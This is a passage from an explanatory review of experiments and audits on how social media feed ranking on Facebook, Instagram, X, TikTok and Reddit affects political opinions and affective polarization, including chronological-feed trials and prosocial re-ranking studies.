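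Cunningham's rough personal estimate was that the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because participants changed feeds for weeks instead of years, their friends and family changed nothing, and Facebook had already cut back partisan content. A true experimental effect of 0.03 s.d. would then correspond to 0.3 to 0.6 s.d. nationally, or roughly a quarter to a half of the rise in affective polarization in the United States between 1978 and 2020.

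He still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with just as much social media show no consistent trend. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material in the United States. These facts are better evidence about the long run than the experiments are, but they concern social media as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

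Earlier research contradicts the 2020 results less clearly than it may seem to. In a study published in 2020, Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for about a month and reported that political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham found that the largest contribution to this fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook would naturally change their answers. Without this question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither of the two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

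Short experiments can detect political effects that are large enough. According to PsyPost, the seven-week test on X found shifts in political opinions of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and a change of that size in affective polarization would have been clear in the 2020 data. In another experiment, described by The Decoder, researchers filtered hostile political posts out of some X users' feeds and amplified them in others'. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about as much as they usually do in three years. So these feelings can change within weeks when a feed change directly targets hostile content, which a chronological feed does not.

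The experiments included only users who consented, which adds some uncertainty that a larger sample cannot remove. Weighting corrects for differences between participants and other users that Meta could measure, but not for a trait like openness to persuasion.

### When everyone else keeps the ranked feed

The experiment also assumed that one person's feed does not depend on anyone else's. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, illustrate the problem with the example of a power grid. Engineers test whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, nothing fails, and they conclude that high demand is harmless. If they raise demand at enough substations, the whole grid goes down, including the control group, and they again see no difference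 between the groups. The comparison misses the effect both times because the substations depend on one another.

Social media users depend on each other in the same way, and Iyer notes that Guess and colleagues listed this among the limits of their study. Writers respond to the reactions that ranking brings them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received. If ranking helps such posts find an approving audience, politicians will write more of them, and followers who use a chronological feed will see them too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same criticism of the 2020 experiment.

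In principle, an experiment could avoid the problem by switching whole clusters of friends and relatives at once, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done so. Other researchers have compared regions that gained internet access or social media at different times, and these studies fairly consistently link social media to more polarization, less trust and more hate crime. They capture effects on whole communities, but rely on the assumption that the timing of access affected politics only through social media. They also cannot separate the effects of a ranked feed from those of a chronological one, since both arrived with the platform.

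A simulation can switch every user's feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and the Enrico Fermi research centre in Rome, describes one based on the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. After filtering, each month's data covered 75 to 90 "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets) and 7,393 to 9,432 users who retweeted them every month of the year.

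The model first estimates which leaders' posts each user sees, based on how often the leaders post and what similar users retweeted the month before. It then estimates the chance that the user retweets a post, based on what share of that leader's posts they had retweeted before. The researchers fitted the model to 55 pairs of consecutive months. For the chronological feed, they changed only the first step, so that each user saw only leaders they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much each one posted. If a user had retweeted only a newspaper that posts 300 times a month and a politician who posts 100 times, three quarters of the posts they saw would come from the newspaper, even if they much preferred the politician. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times for each month.

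Users in the data averaged somewhere between 11 and 52 retweets a month. With everyone on the chronological feed, that average fell by 1.5, or between about 3% and 13%. Engagement rose in 33% of runs, and that share barely changed when the researchers switched only a tenth or half of the users. This suggests that the direction of the change depends on the month and not on chance.

The structure of the debate changed more consistently. In every run, users spread their retweets more evenly, by the equivalent of about one extra leader each, and leaders' audiences overlapped more, so the debate was less divided into separate camps. Even with only 10% of users on the chronological feed, the camps became less separate in 86% of runs. Surveys of individuals cannot detect such a change because it is a property of the network, so the 2020 experiment could have missed a real effect on how the public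 debate was organized.

The simulation only partly answers the objection. It covers all users but holds the leaders' posting fixed, so no politician or newspaper adapts to the new feed. In the model, users do not influence one another within a month, and no effect carries over to the next. The model also assumes that people read as many posts as before, although Facebook users with a chronological feed spent a fifth less time there. Users cannot start retweeting a new leader, and the model tends to overstate how divided the debate was. It gives a good estimate of the effect of changing everyone's feed while their behaviour stays the same. The effect on what people choose to write is still unmeasured.

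### TikTok and YouTube

The 2020 participants who got a chronological feed spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, the platforms with the least evidence. The Facebook results are also harder to apply to these platforms. On TikTok, for example, turning off personalization replaces nearly everything on the screen.

No published randomized experiment appears to have moved TikTok users to the non-personalized feed and measured the result. The closest experiment, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), tested a much smaller change. Regular TikTok users browsed their own "For You" page on a computer for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension hid a small, random fraction of the recommended videos, and participants did not know which session it was. The recommender kept running in both sessions, and twenty minutes is too short to change anyone's habits or opinions.

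Other researchers study TikTok with accounts that they control. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a way to run such tests in the mobile app. They found that the feed became more or less personalized in response to both explicit signals and implicit ones, such as how long the account watched a video. This shows that the feed reacts to behaviour, but tests with automated accounts can't measure how the feed affects people's attitudes or how much of their time it takes up.

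*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier audits were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. Location had a strong effect in its tests. On a loose measure of similarity, the feeds of control accounts were 80 to 90% alike, compared with around 65% when location varied.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment on YouTube's recommendations with 108 undergraduates. Researchers manipulated the students' search and watch histories about the 2016 US presidential election, and concluded that the resulting recommendations reinforced the students' existing political beliefs. This changed what the recommender knew about each student but left personalization on. If the researchers divided the students into two equal groups, the sample was also too small to reliably detect effects below about half a standard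 deviation, roughly 17 times the smallest effect that the 2020 experiment could detect. Small studies that report an effect therefore tend to overstate it, and this one cannot show whether YouTube's recommendations polarize people more than Facebook's feed did.

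## Does switching the algorithm off undo what switching it on did?

The 2020 experiments only moved people from a ranked feed to a chronological one, so they could have missed any lasting effect of earlier years of ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 that tested both directions. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved slightly to the right in their political opinions, while people who switched the other way did not measurably change theirs. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranked feed on and then off again, so it only partly answers whether switching the algorithm off undoes the effect of switching it on.

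### An experiment without the platform's help

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could pay people to stay on one tab without the company's help. YouGov, a polling firm, invited members of its American panel who used X at least several times a month. In July, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, which randomly assigned each person to a feed. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for a second survey, and 4,965 did so, after seven weeks on average.

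At the start, 76% of these users had the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch. The effect of switching the algorithm on comes from comparing people who had to switch with people who did not, among the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed. The effect of switching it off comes from the same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

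The results apply to X as it was that summer, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, a few months after Twitter published its ranking code, and about a year before Musk endorsed Donald Trump.

The study was independent of X and had no access to its logs, so the researchers relied mostly on participants to report which feed they used, and 85% said they had kept to the assigned one always or most of the time. A smaller group also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds and showed which feed they were using. Of these users, 89% were on the assigned feed. Adjusting for noncompliance barely changed the estimates.

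### The two directions side by side

The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations. For the political outcomes, a plus sign means a shift to the right. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 (P = 0.014) | −0.055 (P = 0.081) |
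| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 (P = 0.016) | +0.035 (P = 0.150) |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.083 (P = 0.026) | 0.000 (P = 0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 (P = 0.007) | +0.007 (P = 0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 (P = 0.004) | +0.017 (P = 0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (P = 0.824) | +0.002 (P = 0.883) |

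In an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the shifts in opinion are small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks. The feed had no significant effect on well-being in either direction.

On X, affective polarization did not change when users switched the ranked feed on or off, which limits what the experiment can explain about 2020. If earlier ranking has a lasting effect on policy opinions, a switch-off experiment could miss it. But switching the ranked feed on did not change people's feelings about the parties, so a lasting effect of earlier ranking cannot explain why switching it off didn't change them either. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests this is because political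 identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

The raw percentages show how the four groups compared at the end.

| Measure at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen priorities that are Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Sees the Trump investigations as unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
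| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The "Republican issues" include inflation, immigration and crime. On the three opinion measures, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this if ranking had earlier shifted the long-time users by about the same amount. The effect would then arrive within weeks and level off, since years of exposure had not shifted the long-time users further. But users chose their own starting feed, so the long-time users may have been more conservative to begin with.

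### Is the difference more than chance?

A significant result for one switch and a null result for the other do not prove that the two effects differ, because the null estimate might be imprecise. The direct test is to add the two effects, which would sum to zero if switching off exactly undid switching on.

For the combined index of attitudes, the effects sum to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141. The P values imply standard errors, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. Because the two groups contain different people, these combine to √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049. The sum is therefore 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the true sum were zero, chance would produce a result that far from it about 4 times in 1,000. Gauthier and colleagues put formal tests of symmetry in the paper's supplement, but the published estimates alone make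 it unlikely that the two effects on opinion are equal and opposite.

The same calculation gives a different answer for engagement, where the effects sum to 0.085 with a standard error of about 0.065. Chance alone would produce a sum that far from zero about one time in five. Switching ranking on may therefore raise people's use of X by about as much as switching it off lowers it, which would fit the fall in time spent on Facebook and Instagram in 2020.

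The statistical evidence that the effects on opinions are asymmetric is good, but it depends on splitting the sample in a way the team did not publicly announce in advance. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the study before it began. The public part of the plan describes two groups of about 3,000 Americans, one on each kind of feed, and does not mention separating people by the feed they started with. Comparing everyone assigned to the ranked feed with everyone assigned to the chronological one would have shown almost no effect. Weighting the two effects by the size of the starting groups gives 0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 s.d., about as large as its standard error.

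Splitting the sample is still reasonable, because assigning the ranked feed to someone who already uses it changes nothing. The P value of 0.004 would also remain significant after a correction for testing two directions. But Widmer told Dolan that the asymmetry surprised the team, so they found it in the data rather than predicting it, and nobody has yet replicated it.

The switch-on group, at 1,206 people, is also small for effects of this size. The study had roughly a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 s.d., so the estimate may be too high. The 95% range for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The first survey did not ask about policy priorities, Trump or Ukraine, so the researchers could not measure how far any individual's views on these moved. They relied on random assignment to make the groups alike, and adjusted for partisanship, education and other traits recorded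 at the start.

Dropout is a smaller worry. About 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9% of those who did not have to. The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

### From the ranked feed to the list of followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They argue that the ranked feed introduces users to new accounts, that users follow some of them, and that a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts after the ranking is switched off. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

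The browser extension saved both feeds for each user, so the researchers could measure the change in content by comparing what the user saw with what the other feed would have shown at the same moment. They used Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, to label 268,532 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of author, and had people check its labels.

| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
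|---|---|---|
| Average number of likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranked feed's largest effect was on the kinds of accounts people saw. News organizations, including conservative ones, lost more than half of their share of posts, while entertainers and activists gained. The shift to the right was much smaller, with about 2.5 more conservative posts in every hundred, compared with 1 more liberal post. The ranked feed still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2%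 of what Republicans and independents saw.

After the second survey, the researchers collected the lists of accounts followed by the 2,387 participants who had shared their X usernames. People who had switched the ranked feed on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, by 0.17 s.d., and conservative activists in particular, by 0.18 s.d. They did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets, even though the ranked feed had also promoted liberal activists. People who had switched the ranked feed off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

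Finally, the newly followed accounts changed the chronological feed itself. At the end of the experiment, the extension recorded what the "Following" tab would show to people who had spent seven weeks on "For you". The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the tabs of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

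The content of the feeds also helps explain why switching off did so little. People who left the ranked feed saw more news, both liberal and conservative, and fewer posts from liberal activists. The share of conservative posts in their feeds did not change significantly, but it rose by 0.35 standard deviations for people who switched the ranked feed on. A chronological feed can only reorder posts from sources the user already subscribes to. The simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* has the same limit, so its results include the effects of any connections that began in a ranked feed.

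The main weakness of this evidence is its small sample. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the 9-point rise comes from roughly 150 people. Its 95% range is 2.6 to 15.5 points. The rise is also too large to come only from new followers of conservative accounts. The share of people following any such account rose by 3.7 points, so even if the new followers had seen only conservative posts, the average feed would have gained at most 3.7 points of them. The rest must come from people who already followed some conservative accounts and added more, from differences between the two subsamples, or from chance.

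No participant switched the ranked feed on and then off again, so the experiment could not show whether its effects last. One group switched on and stayed on until the end, and a different group, which had used the ranked feed for years, switched off. Some summaries go further than this design allows. Nature Asia reported that the effects endure after the ranking is removed, and Timothy Graham, writing for QUT, an Australian university, reported that the new habits of following lasted after users switched back. The researchers saw that the first group's chronological tabs had changed, but not how long those users would have kept the new accounts after switching back, or whether their opinions would have changed back too. A direct test would put people on the ranked feed for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed and survey everyone again some months later.

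The experiment also does not show that the newly followed accounts changed people's opinions. People might have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already moved. Opinions could also last for reasons unrelated to the feed, since someone who has made up their mind about a criminal investigation doesn't need daily reminders to keep that view.

### People who had chosen the chronological feed

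The ranked feed was the default, so the researchers could switch it on only for people who had chosen to leave it. These people were slightly older than those still using it, more often had a college degree (63% against 56%), and more often used X for news (73% against 68%). If such people react more strongly to a ranked feed, the asymmetry would come from who they are, not from the direction of the switch.

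Gauthier and colleagues tested this in two ways. They reweighted each starting group to match the other on background traits, and the results held. They also used those traits to predict who would start on the chronological feed, and the feeds' effects did not depend on the prediction. These checks cover only traits the survey recorded. The researchers note that a desire for control, for example, could lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also change how they respond to a ranked one. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same problem in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which collects reactions from four outside experts.

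Many of these users had also probably used the ranked feed before, since Twitter had introduced it seven years earlier. Their opinions still shifted when the experiment returned them to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that first exposure has a lasting effect, because an effect from, say, 2018 should already have been present when the experiment began. Either the earlier influence had faded, which would mean that it does not last, or the ranking had changed since they left it, which is plausible after a change of owner. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, notes that the study provides no information about people who are new to the platform.

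The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. A feed that promoted left-wing activists as effectively might move Democrats instead, or push both sides apart. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in the same collection that the shift is a by-product of the competition for attention. The ranking amplified whatever drew the most engagement, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content, and the direction could differ elsewhere. All four experts considered the study rigorous but agreed that its results might not carry over to other countries.

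Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their mechanism also explains the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where people who lost the ranked feed kept their friends, pages and groups. This is plausible for opinions on policy, but nobody has published a switch-on experiment on either platform to test it. They also argue that leaving a platform should have larger political effects than changing the feed, because it cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The evidence for that is thin, since the shift away from Trump among people who left Facebook in 2020 did not meet the significance threshold.

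### What ranking amplifies on Twitter and X

The experiment's findings about what X promotes partly agree with several other comparisons of the two feeds, made at different times and with different methods. Twitter ran the largest, keeping a holdout group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) used this group to measure how much more widely political posts spread when the company ranked them. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. This was before Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot fully explain the tilt.

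*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking promoted emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and that readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. The study covered the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its code.

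Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to find out why right-leaning accounts did better. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many people saw each account in the chronological and ranked feeds. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. The Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer ranked feeds than chronological ones, and the New York Times in 33 fewer. Political commentators such as Jack Posobiec, a right-wing activist, appeared in more. Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

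Accounts that posted more material that stirs up conflict tended to have greater reach, as did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Such material made up 30% of posts from the average right-leaning account and 22% from the average left-leaning one. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as chance would predict. After adjusting for these factors and verification status, the researchers found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts, but left-leaning accounts still had less reach than neutral ones.

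This is evidence that the ranking could favour the right without detecting anyone's politics. But the analysis is correlational, and the causation could be reversed for Musk's replies, since he may have replied to accounts because the ranked feed had shown them to him.

The most recent audit used AI agents instead of human participants. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 X accounts and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to operate them. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined demographic details from the US census with a political type defined by the Pew Research Center. The model read each post and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. From November 5, 2024, the day of the presidential election, to November 28, every account browsed for eight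 sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half of them on each feed.

The table shows each post type's share of the chronological feed and how much larger or smaller that share was in the ranked feed.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
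| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Right-leaning posts increased by about the same proportion for both kinds of persona. If the feed had only been showing users more of what they agreed with, left-leaning personas would have seen more left-leaning posts instead. The increase was about 3.5 posts in every hundred, close to the 2.5 that Gauthier and colleagues found among real users a year earlier. Toxic posts increased only for left-leaning personas.

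Agents make it possible to hold behaviour constant, but they don't behave like people. Their instructions pushed them to act on at least one post in five, far more often than people normally do, and a ranking system that learns from their activity may respond differently than it would to a person. All the accounts were new, and the study ran in the weeks after a presidential election, an unusual time for political content.

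The right gained more from ranking than the left in all four audits that compared them, under two owners and with different methods. Ranking also promoted hostile or inflammatory posts in all three audits that measured them or something close to them. Milli and colleagues used readers' ratings, Efstratiou and colleagues measured agitating posts, and the study using agents measured toxic and polarizing posts.

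The evidence on news is less consistent. In 2021 Twitter's researchers found that ranking favoured right-leaning news sources over others, but in 2023 ranking reduced the visibility of news outlets on both the left and the right. The change may reflect a new ranking formula or different measures. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a three-week experiment with 243 Twitter users, also found less news in the ranked timeline, but of higher quality. Participants' attitudes stayed largely stable despite quick and sizeable changes in what they saw, but a sample that small would probably miss an effect of 0.12 s.d.

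All these audits use the chronological feed as their baseline, and Gauthier and colleagues' results imply that this baseline is not neutral. If ranking influences whom people follow, the chronological feed already reflects some of that influence, which a comparison between the two feeds leaves out. The agents' accounts are a clear case, because the agents chose whom to follow from a page of suggestions that X supplied.

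## Does ranking for a different goal do more than no ranking?

A platform can keep ranking but change its goal. In the worked example with invented numbers, a stranger's argument led the feed with a score of 0.90, ahead of a friend's photo (0.30) and a news post (0.10). If the platform subtracted 0.70 from the score of any post that a classifier labeled hostile, the argument would fall to 0.20 and appear between the photo and the news post.

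Two experiments tested ranking for a different goal around the 2024 US election, without the platforms' help. One made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, and the other slightly reduced affective polarization, which chronological feeds had not measurably changed. But neither experiment gave any group a chronological feed, so comparing the two approaches means comparing results from different years, platforms and kinds of participant.

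### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

The larger effect comes from the experiment on hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers classed posts that expressed four or more of these attitudes as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

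The researchers ran two parallel trials, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number participants saw by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised the number by 23%. In both trials, the researchers left the feed alone for three days, changed it for seven and surveyed participants the day after.

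| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (95% range 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The confidence intervals for the two next-day results only just exclude zero, but the results come from separate groups of people and point in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the later survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

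The two trials changed feelings by similar amounts, although the first altered the feed much more. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so by a rough calculation the first trial removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the second added about 4. Nyhan and colleagues suspected from their 2020 experiment that adding such posts would inflame people more than removing them would calm people. These figures fit that idea, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm it.

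The researchers accepted only people whose feed was at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The experiment also covered only X's website. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*) that the effects might fade or build up over time. The evidence on whether the platform loses engagement is mixed. The 2024 text reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, while The Decoder reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

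### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether re-ranking works over a longer period and on more than one platform. They held a competition for new ranking systems, and a panel of academic judges helped choose three. The organizers added two of their own, built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for both systems. The team recruited 9,386 users between July and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to one of the five systems or to the platforms' usual ranking. A browser extension altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit.

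| Ranker | What it changed | People | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | 1,312 | −0.015 s.d. |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage, fearmongering and threats | 1,400 | −0.042 s.d. (significant) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied political stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 s.d. |
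| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | 1,433 | −0.011 s.d. |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable, politically balanced news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044 s.d. (significant) |

The control group had 2,729 people. The group sizes add up to more than 9,386 because they include about 300 people who did not complete the first survey.

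The experiment ran for six months, until February 2025, but the last survey was in January, three to four months after the rankers started. About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so dropout probably did not cause the effects.

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance and later merged two of them, meaningful connections and other experiences on the platforms, into one index. The table shows the average effect of all five rankers.

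| Outcome | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 s.d. | Yes |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 s.d. | Yes |
| Active time per day | Facebook −0.37 minutes, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Yes |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 s.d. | No |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 s.d. | No |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 s.d. | No |
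| Well-being | −0.003 s.d. | No |
| Knowledge of political news | −0.024 s.d. | No |
| Negative emotions, asked within the feed | −0.016 on the survey's scale | No |

Among the secondary outcomes, general trust in other people rose by 0.062 standard deviations. Even the Add News group, which saw more news, did not score higher on news knowledge.

The fall in polarization is small and fairly fragile. Its P value is about 0.02, which would not meet a threshold adjusted for nine outcomes (about 0.006). The results for all five rankers point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rankers share one control group, so anything unusual about that group would skew all five results. The gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change that is not significant by itself. About half of the improvement came from people feeling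 cooler towards their own party. That reduces affective polarization as researchers define it, but it is probably not what most people hope for when they ask for a less divisive feed.

Add News, the ranker that reduced polarization most, also worsened people's experience of the feed. It lowered the index of positive experiences by 0.068 s.d., and Challenging Stereotypes lowered it by 0.064 s.d. The index is based on whether people reported making a meaningful connection, learning something useful, seeing something that affected them badly or seeing content they considered bad for the world. Both rankers added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that these posts crowded out others that people valued. The ranker that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization by almost as much as Add News and did not significantly worsen people's experience.

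On their computers, participants spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Relative to those amounts, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. Four of the five rankers increased time on X, while Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute a day. If X's own ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, none of the rankers should have increased it. But the extension did not track phones, so some of the extra time on X's website may have replaced time on the phone app.

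Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Writers might also change what they post to suit the new ranking. The experiment provides no direct evidence for either expectation, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand people whose friends kept the old ones.

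### Why these changes moved attitudes and chronological feeds did not

Part of the contrast comes down to statistical precision.

| Change | Platform and year | Length before attitudes were measured | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About six weeks on average | None detected, margin of error about 0.03 s.d. |
| Chronological feed | X, 2023 | About seven weeks | +0.002 s.d. on an index that includes partisanship, not significant |
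| Leaving Facebook | Facebook, 2020 | About five weeks | −0.031 s.d., not significant |
| Five prosocial rankers | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Up to four months | −0.027 s.d. |
| Fewer hostile posts | X, 2024 | Seven days | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, roughly −0.06 s.d. |

The last figure is converted from points to standard deviations (s.d.). In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap in warmth between the parties had an s.d. of 35 points, so a change of 2.1 points is about 0.06 s.d., assuming feelings towards people's own party stayed the same.

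The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on polarization of 0.027 s.d., while the 2020 experiment was large enough to detect effects of about 0.032 s.d. or more. A chronological feed could therefore have reduced polarization by as much as the five rankers did without the 2020 experiment detecting it. The main evidence that re-ranking does more than no ranking is the X experiment with hostile posts, whose effect would probably have been visible in the 2020 data. The X result is compatible with the 2020 findings because the two experiments changed different things on different platforms, although a reaction collected by Science Media Centre Spain describes the X experiment as a direct challenge to those findings.

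The X experiment may have had a larger effect because it targeted the content that causes hostility. Piccardi and colleagues argue that chronological order is a "more diffuse" change, and the figures support them. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed had between one and two fewer uncivil posts in every hundred than the ranked one, while the extension on X removed nearly ten hostile posts in every hundred. The two studies defined hostile content differently, but the gap is large. The finding that more hostile posts made feelings colder also supports this explanation.

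The Add News ranker removed nothing, yet it reduced polarization as much as the ranker that demoted toxic posts, so demoting hostile posts cannot be the only way to reduce it. But more news does not always reduce polarization. In 2023, X's chronological feed contained more than twice as much news as its ranked feed, and people who switched to it did not feel differently about the parties. The source of the news may matter, because Add News drew on outlets from the left, the centre and the right, whether or not the user followed them.

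Another explanation is that chronological order removes useful filtering along with harmful promotion. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased posts from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues argue that this increase happened partly because the company was limiting misinformation through its ranking at the time. If both kinds of post polarize people, the two changes could cancel out. Re-ranking avoids this problem because it starts from a feed the platform has already filtered.

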